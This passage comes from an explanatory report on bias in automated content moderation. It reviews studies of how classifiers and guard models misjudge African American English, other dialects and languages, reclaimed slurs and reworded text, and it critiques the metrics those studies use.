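A vendor could object that these studies measure swearing rather than dialect. If the AAE samples contain more profanity and slurs, a classifier that treats everyone's swearing alike will flag them more often. If the forum bans swearing, those flags are correct.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested this objection. They trained simple classifiers based on words and short phrases on five Twitter datasets, then ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose language Blodgett's model classed as mostly Black-aligned or mostly white-aligned. The table gives the flag rates for the main harmful labels.

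| Dataset and who labelled it | Label | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 2016, feminist and anti-racist activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 2017, crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 2017, crowd workers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 2017, a different group of researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 2018, crowd workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
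| 2018, crowd workers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |

The activists' labels produced about the same ratio as the crowd workers' labels for "abusive", so recruiting people who care about discrimination didn't solve the problem. The crowd workers' backgrounds may matter too. Nearly half of those who labelled the 2018 dataset were in Venezuela, and its creators didn't examine whether this affected the labels.

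Davidson and colleagues then repeated the comparison on only the tweets containing a particular word, a form of conditional statistical parity. They chose "bitch" and the form of the n-word ending in "-a", which Black Americans often use casually. The n-word appeared in about 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively.

They concluded that the disparities tended to persist, though they were usually smaller. But if a developer blocks everything with a harmful label, most of the remaining difference disappears for the two classifiers trained on crowd workers' labels, because both flagged nearly every tweet containing either word, in both dialects. The 2017 classifier labelled 57.8% of the AAE tweets with the n-word and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech, and nearly all the rest as offensive. The two classifiers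 that looked for sexism still applied that label more often to AAE tweets with the n-word. One applied it to 14.7% of them, compared with 10.0% of the white-aligned tweets.

These two words can't explain most of the overall gap, though. The 2017 classifier gave one of its two harmful labels to 22.2% of AAE tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing either word, those tweets would account for at most about 3.5 points of the gap. Other swear words, harmless slang and grammar could contribute to the rest, but the study can't separate their effects.

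A more recent test has the same weakness. Ghimire ran toxic-bert, an open classifier, on 10,000 tweets that Blodgett's model classified as AAE and 10,000 that it classified as Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for Standard American English. The average identity hate score was nearly nine times as high for AAE, but only 0.046. Ghimire also reports a higher false positive rate for AAE at every threshold except the two extremes. But he assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so this rate is just the share of tweets flagged, whether or not they were harmful.

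Ghimire's results fit the swearing explanation quite well. The average obscenity score was 0.186 for AAE and 0.077 for Standard English. The median toxicity score for AAE tweets was only about 0.05, so at least half scored very low, and a minority with high scores raised the average. The high-scoring tweets may be the ones with swear words, but Ghimire doesn't report a comparison that excludes tweets with swear words.

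### The same prompts in six kinds of English

Translating a text into another dialect avoids much of this difficulty, because both versions should have the same meaning and deserve the same label. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) did this with prompts for image generators in *Not Safe for All*. They used GPT-5.4 to translate 2,400 harmless captions of everyday scenes and 2,216 prompts for harmful images, each from Standard American English into five other varieties of English.

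They then ran the prompts through three filters. NSFW-T is a small open classifier. LatentGuard, also open, compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts. "OMod" is their name for OpenAI's Moderation API. They don't state which model the API used, but they mention that it also accepts images, which suggests the current GPT-4o-based model.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T (FPR / FNR) | LatentGuard (FPR / FNR) | OpenAI (FPR / FNR) |
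|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% / 28.4% | 3.8% / 62.7% | 0.21% / 70.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% / 11.9% | 8.1% / 47.6% | 0.09% / 73.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% / 23.9% | 2.8% / 54.8% | 0.21% / 71.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% / 25.9% | 8.6% / 58.1% | 0.25% / 71.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% / 30.6% | 1.3% / 65.4% | 0.17% / 70.2% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% / 26.8% | 6.5% / 58.3% | 0.17% / 74.6% |

Switching to AAE doubled NSFW-T's false positive rate. The classifier gave a harmless caption about a boy on a skateboard a score of 0.05 in Standard English and 0.92 in AAE, although the AAE version contained no swearing. This is fairly strong evidence that swearing alone doesn't explain the higher scores for AAE, at least for this classifier. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grammar, because the translation also changed some words, such as by describing the boy as "doing a sick jump trick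 and stuff".

NSFW-T and LatentGuard also caught more of the harmful prompts when they were written in AAE. Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard as "over-flagging" toxic prompts in dialect, but a filter is supposed to flag toxic prompts. Both filters produced more false alarms and fewer misses on AAE, much as they would with a lower threshold.

OpenAI's service erred in the opposite direction. It flagged about 2 of the 2,400 harmless AAE captions, compared with 5 in Standard English. But it missed about 69 more of the harmful prompts in AAE than in Standard English, and about 102 more in Jamaican English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found a similar pattern in two chat models, which refused fewer requests when the instruction was in AAE or Singaporean English.

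An unfamiliar spelling might confuse a filter whether or not it belongs to a dialect. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the Standard English prompts. They used a separate model, CLIP, to measure how far each dialect translation was from the original prompt, and adjusted the number of typos until the misspelled version was equally far from it. If the typos had caused the same errors, the dialect itself wouldn't have been the problem.

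The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point in every comparison, so they can't explain the jump for AAE or Chicano English. They may explain part of the drop in the share of harmful prompts that OpenAI's service caught. Typos alone reduced that share by 1.2 percentage points in the AAE comparison, out of a total drop of 3.1, and by 2.8 points in the Jamaican comparison, out of 4.6. Much of OpenAI's problem with Jamaican English may therefore be a general difficulty with unusual spelling.

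The translations are another weakness, because no native speakers wrote or checked them. Kim and colleagues had a different model translate the prompts back into Standard English and found that almost all kept their meaning. This check wouldn't reveal an exaggerated imitation of the dialect, because a caricature of AAE can translate back into an ordinary sentence.

### How little of this concerns commercial services

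Davidson and colleagues tested classifiers they had trained themselves, and toxic-bert is an open model. Toxic-bert resembles the English classifier that Clarifai has withdrawn, since both are BERT models fine-tuned on comments from the same public competition, but the two may still score the same text differently.

Sap and colleagues give a small demonstration with Perspective:

| Phrase | Perspective's toxicity score |
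|---|---|
| "I saw him yesterday." | 6% |
| "I saw his ass yesterday." | 95% |
| "What's up, bro!" | 7% |
| "Wussup" followed by the n-word ending in "-a" | 90% |

In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him", and the greeting can be friendly. Perspective's scores evidently didn't account for either use. But both high-scoring phrases contain a word that is offensive in other settings, so they don't show how Perspective scored AAE without such words. Sap and colleagues mention a broader 2019 test that found similar racial bias in Perspective, which then used an older type of neural network than the one in the later audits.

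*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with toxicity ratings from people with different beliefs. For anti-Black language, the scores better matched the ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs. These people tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic, and African American English (AAE) as more toxic, than other raters did. The comparison doesn't give a false positive rate for AAE.

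Hartmann and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on commercial services, though they didn't set out to test dialect. Two of them coded the reasons for a sample of false positives and attributed 7% of Amazon's and OpenAI's to dialect, 6% of Microsoft's, 5% of Perspective's and 1% of Google's. These shares could be small because the services handle dialect well or because the datasets contain little of it. They also had separate codes for slurs and reclaimed slurs, so they may have coded some mistakes on African American English under those instead of dialect.

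Kim and colleagues' test of OpenAI's service is the most direct, and it found no over-moderation of AAE. But it used image captions, which are a narrow sample of what people write. A caption about an unmade bed is unlikely to be flagged in any dialect, so the result doesn't show how the service treats two friends joking or arguing in AAE. Testing that would require ordinary AAE messages, with and without swearing, labelled by speakers of the dialect.

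### Languages other than English

Hartmann and colleagues note that moderation systems often perform worse in languages other than English, and cite tests in Hindi and Arabic. When OpenAI introduced its current moderation model in 2024, it reported better results than the previous model in all but one of 40 languages. In Spanish, German, French, Chinese and several others, the new model did better than the old one had done in English.

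OpenAI tested both models on its own data, using a score that measures how well a model ranks unsafe text above safe text. The company reported a 6.4-fold improvement in Telugu. Since the score can't exceed 1, the old model must have scored about 0.16 or less, which means OpenAI had been offering a service that barely worked in a language with tens of millions of speakers.

A classifier that works well in a standard language may work less well in its dialects. Kim and colleagues also translated their prompts into German and Arabic. OpenAI's service flagged 31.9% of the harmful prompts in standard German, slightly more than in English, but only 24.1% in Bavarian. It flagged 27.7% in standard Arabic and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. False positives were rare throughout.

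Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used HateCheck and its multilingual version, with sentences written or checked by native-speaking experts. The harmless sentences resembled hate speech, for example by quoting it to oppose it, and the hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing. The table gives the results for the two largest guard models in five of the languages.

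| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B (FPR / FNR) | PolyGuard (FPR / FNR) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% / 15.9% | 65.4% / 5.5% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% / 24.3% | 61.2% / 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

Both models missed far more hate speech in Hindi than in English. An auditor who looked only at false positives would not see this and would conclude that Hindi speakers fared best. The Hindi sentences were in Latin script, as a lot of informal Hindi is online. Sabadin and colleagues also tested a simple word list, but its Hindi entries were in Devanagari script, so it flagged none of the sentences and had a false positive rate of zero.

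Measured error rates will vary somewhat between languages by chance alone. If a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and an auditor tested 100 sentences in each, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 9 percentage points on average. Sabadin and colleagues found that the two larger models' false positive rates varied no more than chance would produce, but that their miss rates varied far more. For these models, the main difference between languages was therefore how much protection speakers received.

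Larger models helped in some languages much more than in others. In nine of the languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing.

All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and two of them co-founded it, so they have an interest in showing that existing systems rely too much on vocabulary. They disclose these ties, and other researchers can repeat the test because the models and sentences are public. A more serious limitation is that the guard models' developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot, not to find hate speech. That mismatch may partly explain the high false positive rates, but it doesn't easily explain why the models missed so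 much more in Arabic and Hindi than in English.

### Remedies and their costs

Telling annotators a tweet's dialect costs little, and in Sap and colleagues' experiment it led them to label fewer tweets "offensive". But if a model identifies the dialect, annotators will be told the wrong one for some tweets. Asking speakers of African American English (AAE) to label AAE tweets avoids that problem, but it costs more and requires enough speakers for several to label each tweet.

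Developers can also change how the classifier learns. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) uses adversarial training, in which a second model tries to tell from the classifier's internal representation of a tweet whether the tweet is in AAE. The classifier learns to predict the abuse label while making the dialect hard to detect. This could discourage it from treating harmless features of AAE as evidence of abuse, even if the annotators were biased against those features. But it could also weaken the classifier's response to insults found mainly in AAE, because those words help identify the dialect.

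The results of debiasing can also be hard to judge. If annotators wrongly labelled harmless AAE as abusive, an improved classifier will match their labels less often, and its measured accuracy may fall. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) both use dialect labels inferred with Blodgett's method. A remedy can therefore appear to work on tweets that the dialect model labels as AAE while doing less for AAE that the model misses.

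Kim and colleagues tested the effect of adding other dialects to the training data by retraining a classifier with the same architecture as NSFW-T. When they used only Standard American English, the classifier's false positive rate for the other dialects differed from its rate for Standard American English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The difference disappeared when they used equal amounts of all six varieties.

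They consider balanced data impractical to collect for many dialects, but their own results suggest that developers may not need it. When other dialects made up 1% of the training set (roughly 40 prompts) and Standard English made up the rest, the average difference was only about 0.1 points. With half as many dialect prompts, the difference was 5.2 points and varied widely between training runs. Showing the classifier those prompts more often reduced the difference to 3.0 points.

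The classifier would probably need far more examples to learn real dialects. The same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the classifier only had to learn that model's version of each dialect. The harmless and harmful prompts also came from different datasets, which could have made them unusually easy to tell apart. Several versions of the classifier were more than 99.9% accurate, which no moderation service is likely to achieve on real conversations.

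A developer who can't retrain a commercial classifier can raise its threshold, but this lets through more abuse, including abuse aimed at AAE speakers. Sabadin and colleagues argue that developers should measure how a fix for one community's false positives affects that community's protection before they consider the fix finished. A higher threshold for AAE alone would leave other text unaffected, but the developer would have to infer each user's dialect, which might effectively sort users by race. Abusive users could also improve their chances of evading the classifier by imitating AAE.

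## Reclaimed slurs: the same word with opposite meanings

The meaning of a slur often depends on who uses it. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use to express solidarity or pride, while the same word from an outsider is usually an attack. A moderation classifier that receives only the text has no record of who is speaking or to whom.

Most of the research concerns the n-word, the f-word (here a slur against gay men) and the b-word (against women). *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of reclaiming such words. In pride reclamation, the slur becomes an acceptable name for the group. In insular reclamation, it stays unacceptable as a general name, but members use it with one another to express camaraderie. The audience therefore matters too, since a greeting that is friendly in a group chat could offend if the same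 person sent it to a stranger.

### What the words leave open

HateCheck labels the test sentence "You are just a [n-word] to me" hateful and "I really do love my [n-word]s, man" harmless. Sabadin and colleagues compare the two to show that the same word can dehumanise people or express affection for them. In the harmless sentence, the speaker goes on to call these people the closest thing to family.

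The surrounding words suggest the right label in both cases, but they aren't conclusive. Many readers would object to the affectionate sentence if its writer were white, however warmly he meant it. The hateful sentence might be from a Black employee quoting a manager. A moderator would want to know the writer's race, the writer's relationship with the reader, and whether the words are a quotation. On a forum, the moderator could look for this information in the writer's profile and the earlier messages.

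Real posts can offer much less context. One post in Chance and colleagues' dataset reads, in full, "this [n-word] DOUBLED DOWN????" It could be banter between Black friends or a racist's comment on a politician. Perspective scored it at least 0.73 for identity attacks.

### From drag queens to HateCheck

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers attribute this partly to mock impoliteness, the playful insults that LGBTQ people exchange and that help them cope with hostility. Perspective did not recognise when conventionally offensive words had a different meaning in this setting.

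Unlike most of the audits so far, this study grouped texts by author. But an account's toxicity level doesn't show how often Perspective misjudged its texts, and the comparison with white nationalists partly reflects the fact that Perspective measures rudeness, since white nationalists can write politely.

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) directly measured errors on reclaimed slurs. They wrote 81 harmless sentences containing these slurs and tested four classifiers on them. Two were BERT models they had trained on the 2017 and 2018 Twitter datasets whose labels Sap and colleagues examined. The other two were commercial products, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows how many sentences each classifier flagged.

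| Slur | Sentences | BERT, 2017 data | BERT, 2018 data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-word | 19 | 2 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| F-word, long and short forms | 32 | 32 | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| Q-word (against LGBTQ people) | 15 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| B-word | 15 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 81 | 49 | 54 | 58 | 66 |

The classifiers correctly labeled 39.5%, 33.3%, 28.4% and 18.5% of the sentences, in the order of the columns, so all four did worse than a coin toss. Each of them passed at least 98% of the harmless sentences with ordinary profanity, so they weren't reacting to swearing in general.

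HateCheck also has 144 sentences that use slurs hatefully. Perspective flagged 66% of these, compared with 72% of the reclaimed uses. SiftNinja flagged 50% of the hateful uses and 81% of the reclaimed ones. Different mixes of slurs in the two sets may explain some of these differences, but the results give no evidence that either service distinguishes hateful uses from reclaimed ones.

The BERT models had the same design, but one passed 17 of the 19 sentences with the n-word and the other passed none, so training data evidently matters a great deal. A more recent model is only partly better. Sabadin and colleagues found that the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, flagged 52% of HateCheck's reclaimed uses of slurs.

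These are also the easy cases, since Röttger and colleagues included only sentences whose label was clear without further context. Their annotators agreed almost perfectly. The evidence is also limited to English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) omits reclaimed slurs because most of its ten languages have no direct equivalents.

### Disagreement within the group

One response to such failures is to have members of the targeted group label the data. Chance and colleagues tested this approach on 300 posts, 100 for each of the n-word, f-word and b-word. Nearly all came from Twitter or an existing hate speech dataset. The researchers recruited 21 annotators through organisations for Black, LGBTQ and women AI researchers, and each annotated posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Their dataset, IYKYK ("if you know, you know"), was published in April 2026.

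The annotators answered several questions about each post, some of which told them what to assume about the post's author. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Question | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed, if the author belongs to the group? | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
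| Is the use derogatory, with no assumption about the author? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Report as hate speech, if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report as hate speech, if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Researchers usually want an alpha of about 0.8, and all the values here are far below that. Alpha can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because chance alone would then produce a lot of agreement. That may explain the −0.06, if most annotators wanted to report most uses of the n-word by outsiders. It is less likely to explain the low alpha for the question about reclaimed use, because all the annotators agreed on only 11% to 13% of posts, even with the two kinds of reclamation combined.

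Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements were about who had reclaimed the word. A trans interviewee thought gay men had reclaimed the f-slur, and that trans people were therefore outsiders to it.

Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's identity-attack scores with the share of annotators who would report each post. For posts with the n-word, the scores were much closer to that share when annotators assumed the author was not Black (an average difference of 0.14) than when they assumed the author was Black (0.42). Perspective gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40. The assumption about the author made almost no difference for the f-word, and for the b-word the scores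 were slightly closer when annotators assumed the author belonged to the targeted group.

The sample limits how far these figures apply elsewhere. The researchers chose posts that another classifier had rated either highly toxic or not toxic, so the mix doesn't resemble ordinary conversation. Six people annotated the n-word posts, and the researchers don't present these annotators as representative of Black internet users.

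### Eight models and Perspective

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) later used the same 300 posts to audit possible replacements for Perspective. It tested four moderation systems (OpenAI's Moderation API, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a model trained on the WildChat conversations), with Perspective as a baseline. For each post, it compared each system's answer, reclaimed or derogatory, with the annotators' majority view.

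They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

Correcting for chance matters because the majority of annotators considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would therefore be about 59% accurate, but its kappa would be 0 because that is the agreement expected by chance. For a system that answered "reclaimed" half the time, a kappa of 0.30 would correspond to an accuracy of 65%, and a kappa of −0.10 to 45%.

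For the three slurs combined, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Moderation API exceeded the 59% baseline, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard had the lowest accuracy, 37%, because it flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the others.

Agreement was worst for the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative and the highest, from Llama 3.1, was 0.04. Chance and Chang conclude that all the systems fail most on language reclaimed in Black communities. However, with 100 posts, a system that guessed could easily have a kappa between about −0.2 and 0.2. On whether the n-word was reclaimed, the annotators agreed with each other no more often than if they had guessed, so no system could be expected to match their majority view closely.

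The flag rates are stronger evidence of over-moderation than the kappas. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, and WildGuard flagged all of them. A system that flags nearly everything will flag many harmless posts, however the disputed ones are labelled. But these results, like HateCheck's, also show serious problems with the f-word, so they don't establish that Black users always fare worst.

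The "derogatory" label also covers more than attacks. Annotators could label a use as pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither, and Chance and Chang counted "neither" as derogatory. Some posts used the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette, and others used the b-word for an actual dog. "Neither" would be the correct answer for these posts, but a system that classified them as harmless could then be marked wrong.

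Another difficulty is that most of the moderation systems don't report whether a post is derogatory, so Chance and Chang treated a general "unsafe" or "harmful" flag as if it meant "derogatory". But a post might use a slur affectionately and also describe buying drugs, so the flag could be correct. This is a minor problem for Llama Guard 3, which nearly always gave hate as its reason. WildGuard's flags are harder to interpret because it gives no category and its developers built it mainly to judge requests to a chatbot.

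The results for OpenAI's service are harder to interpret because Chance and Chang report labels and written reasons from it, while OpenAI documents only flags and scores. The labels may have come from a language model running alongside the service, so the service's above-baseline accuracy isn't reliable evidence about the moderation model. The harassment and hate scores are better evidence. Many reclaimed posts received raised scores, while many derogatory ones, especially those with the b-word, had hate scores close to zero.

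### Writing an exception into the policy

Chance and Chang also tested whether an exception in a guard model's written policy would solve the problem. They took ShieldGemma's standard hate speech policy, which mentions racial slurs, and added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 score for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit.

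This F1 score measures how well a classifier identifies reclaimed posts, not harmful ones. A classifier that passed all 300 posts would be correct 59% of the time and identify every reclaimed post, which gives an F1 of 0.74. ShieldGemma could therefore raise its F1 considerably just by flagging fewer posts.

That seems to be most of what happened. The table shows the average change in the score ShieldGemma gave for a policy violation.

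| Posts | Reclaimed | Derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| N-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| B-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Suppose a reclaimed post and a derogatory post with the n-word both scored 0.60 under the standard policy. If each score fell by the average for its type of post, they would score 0.45 and 0.47 respectively, and both would pass at the threshold of 0.5. This would remove a false positive but add a false negative, much as raising the threshold would.

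Overall, the average fall was larger for reclaimed posts than for derogatory ones, so the new sentence may have had some of the intended effect. But the fall was nearly equal for the two uses of the n-word, and for the b-word it was larger for derogatory posts, so most of the useful difference probably came from the f-word. Comparing the ROC AUC before and after the change would show whether ShieldGemma had become better at separating the two uses.

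For the general models, Chance and Chang added definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompt. F1 scores improved for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and the WildChat model. The prompt with definitions also told the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author belonged to the group. The prompt without definitions didn't include this instruction, so some of the improvement could have come from the assumption rather than the definitions. Testing each addition separately would distinguish their effects.

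Chance and Chang argue that the definitions changed how the models justified their answers more than how they decided. With definitions, the models used words such as "identity" and "camaraderie" in their explanations for all three slurs, and left out more specific observations, such as that a use of the b-word was playful. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. This is weak evidence of confusion, because a model that correctly applied the definition might well write that a use was "not reclamatory", and the word count ignores the "not".

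Llama Guard 3's behavior is a simpler reason to doubt that better wording is enough. Its hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of characteristics such as race. Affectionate use of a slur between friends doesn't fit that description, so the policy needed no exception, yet the model often flagged it. Chance and Chang classify Llama Guard 3 as a system that users can't steer, but it accepts a written policy. They ran it only with its standard categories, so they didn't test the effect of an explicit exception.

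### Telling the classifier who is speaking

If the right label depends on the speaker, developers could give the classifier information about the speaker. The annotators' answers support this for the n-word, since they were much less willing to report a post when they supposed its author was Black. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, annotators likewise judged tweets in African American English less harshly after considering the author's likely race.

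Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) organised a competition to test how well systems could detect reclaimed slurs with and without the author's biography. It attracted 19 teams and covered Italian, Spanish and English (*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, 2026). The organisers included biographies because reclamation is tied to legitimacy, roughly whether the speaker has the standing to use the word (MultiPRIDE, *Introduction to the Task*).

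Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to make more use of the biographies. They had a language model guess from each tweet and biography whether the author was affiliated with the LGBTQ+ community, trained a second model to predict those guesses, and combined this second model with a classifier for reclaimed slurs. The combination did no better than an ordinary classifier that read the tweet and biography together. Its average F1 was 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for the ordinary classifier. Neither difference was statistically significant.

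This result leaves open whether identity is useful, because both systems had the same information and the guesses added none. It also shows how little a biography may contain. In one Spanish tweet, the author says they woke up more of a [slur] than on any other day, but their biography gives only a profession, architect, and a city in Colombia.

Knowing that someone belongs to the group isn't enough to identify a reclaimed use either. In the Italian data, the language model labelled 430 tweets as written by affiliated authors, but only 207 tweets contained a reclaimed use. Even if every label were correct and every reclaimed use came from an affiliated author, more than half of those 430 tweets would use the term in some other way. Members of a group can also mention a slur neutrally or insult each other with it.

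A company that infers who is gay in order to treat their posts more fairly has created a list of people it thinks are gay, which could endanger them if it leaked or a hostile government demanded it. The list would also contain mistakes. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the problems of consent, stereotyping and misclassification, and used their guesses only for training. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities for moderation at all, because it supports surveillance.

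Letting users declare their own identity would avoid the guessing, but anyone could lie. If writing "gay man" in a profile allowed someone to use the f-slur, people who wanted to harass gay men would soon write it. Checking the claims would require evidence of sexuality or race, which is a worse intrusion than the original guess. People who aren't publicly out would have to choose between disclosing their sexuality and having their posts flagged.

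Some platforms could let readers choose which words to filter. This requires no information about who wrote a message, but Chance and colleagues cite a participant in an earlier study who objected to a setting that filters the n-word. A Black user who turned it on to avoid racist abuse would also lose friends' ordinary messages that use the word.

Chance and Chang suggest sending cases that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers and involving the affected communities in writing the rules. A reviewer can read the rest of the conversation and see how the recipient responded, often without establishing anyone's identity. Human review is slower and more expensive than automatic moderation, and harmless posts would wait in the queue with abusive ones. Recruiting reviewers from those communities wouldn't guarantee consistent decisions. Annotators who assumed an author belonged to their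 own group still disagreed about which posts to report, so a platform would have to decide how many reviewers must object before it removes a post.

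## Rewording: whether a decision survives a change that keeps the meaning

A moderation classifier can fail when the same word has opposite meanings, as with a reclaimed slur, and also when people express the same meaning in different words. If two texts deserve the same label but the classifier labels them differently, at least one label is wrong. An auditor can therefore find unreliable decisions without first labelling every text harmful or harmless.

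*Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing* (Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy, 2021) uses the term "language invariant" for properties of a text, such as sentiment, that should stay the same when someone translates or paraphrases it, and uses these properties to test translation and paraphrasing systems. An audit of a moderation classifier uses the same idea to test the classifier, assuming that the rewording left the text as harmful or harmless as before. If that assumption is false, the auditor counts a fault in the rewording as a fault in the classifier.

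### Two ways to count changed decisions

Let Ŷ again be the classifier's decision about a text, and let Ŷ′ be its decision about the reworded version. Auditors can compare the two sets of decisions in two ways:

change in flag rate = | P(Ŷ′ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1) |

flip rate = P(Ŷ′ ≠ Ŷ)

The change in flag rate compares totals, while the flip rate compares the two decisions about each text. The table shows three invented classifiers, each tested on 1,000 texts.

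| | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Change in flag rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 60 | 60 | 0 points | 12% |
| Classifier B | 90 | 30 | 6 points | 12% |
| Classifier C | 120 | 0 | 12 points | 12% |

All three classifiers changed their decision about 120 texts. For classifier A, the newly flagged and newly unflagged texts cancel out, so an auditor who looked only at flag rates would conclude that rewording had no effect.

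The random baseline in *FairMod*, acharaakshit's code for the 2025 audit, is a more extreme case. It labels each text safe or unsafe with equal probability, so it would flag about half of the originals and half of the rewordings. Its flag rate would hardly change, but about half of its decisions would flip.

The change in flag rate can't be larger than the flip rate, because the difference between the number of texts that become flagged and the number that stop being flagged can't exceed their sum. The change in flag rate is still useful, especially when reported with its sign, because it shows whether rewording makes a classifier stricter or more lenient overall.

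### Translation and paraphrase in the 2025 audit

Achara and Chhabra tested the robustness of the same four services whose flag rates they compared. They reworded each comment in two ways, by round-trip translation from English into German and back, and by having GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI language model, paraphrase it.

For OpenAI's service, the reported changes are 4.7% to 5.7% after translation, depending on the set of comments, and 20.1% to 31.8% after paraphrase. It isn't clear what these percentages measure. The paper's formula defines robustness as the difference between the flag rates before and after rewording, but the results table is headed "Moderation Change", which could mean the share of individual decisions that changed. The README for *FairMod* lists one notebook for robustness and another that computes the percentages of safe-to-unsafe and unsafe-to-safe changes, but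 it doesn't identify which measure the table contains.

Whether the table gives flip rates or changes in flag rate, the flip rate is at least as high as the figure shown, so at least 20.1% of OpenAI's decisions flipped after paraphrase in every set of comments. If the table gives changes in flag rate, the flip rate could be much higher. For example, a fall of 20.1 percentage points could come from 25% of comments changing from unsafe to safe and 4.9% changing the other way, for a flip rate of 29.9%.

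The direction of a flip determines what kind of mistake it could be. A flip from unsafe to safe creates a false negative if the reworded comment is still harmful, but corrects a false positive if the comment was harmless to begin with. The flip rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so an auditor also needs labels for at least some of the texts.

### How much of the change was deserved

Achara and Chhabra instructed GPT-3.5 only to "Rewrite the comment", without asking it to keep the meaning or tone, and some of the paraphrases in their examples are less rude than the originals. Suppose someone writes "The tax cut only helps the rich, you moron", and the model returns "The tax cut mainly benefits wealthy people". The political claim is the same but the insult is gone. A toxicity classifier should change its decision, because rudeness is part of what it measures.

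Achara and Chhabra checked two samples by hand. In one, 19 of 200 harmful texts had become harmless after rewording, and in the other, 16 of 100 had. The margins of error are about 4 and 7 percentage points.

Changes of meaning on this scale probably explain some of OpenAI's flips, but not all. Even if every comment in the audit had been harmful and paraphrasing had made 16% of them harmless, that would be less than the smallest change after paraphrase, 20.1%. Many of the comments were harmless to begin with, so the share of justified flips should be smaller. But a comment can become less rude without becoming harmless, and a service with a threshold between the two versions' scores could reasonably flag only the original.

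Other tools for rewording text have similar problems. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that generates altered versions of texts for robustness tests. Its developers had a language model judge whether the two texts in each of 313 pairs had the same meaning. The average rate of "same meaning" judgements was 0.67 for changes meant to preserve the meaning and 0.15 for changes meant to alter it. By the model's standard, about a third of the rewordings meant to preserve the meaning changed it. An auditor who skipped this check would count some correct decisions as failures, because the classifier would be right to treat the two texts differently.

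### Why one group's decisions may change more

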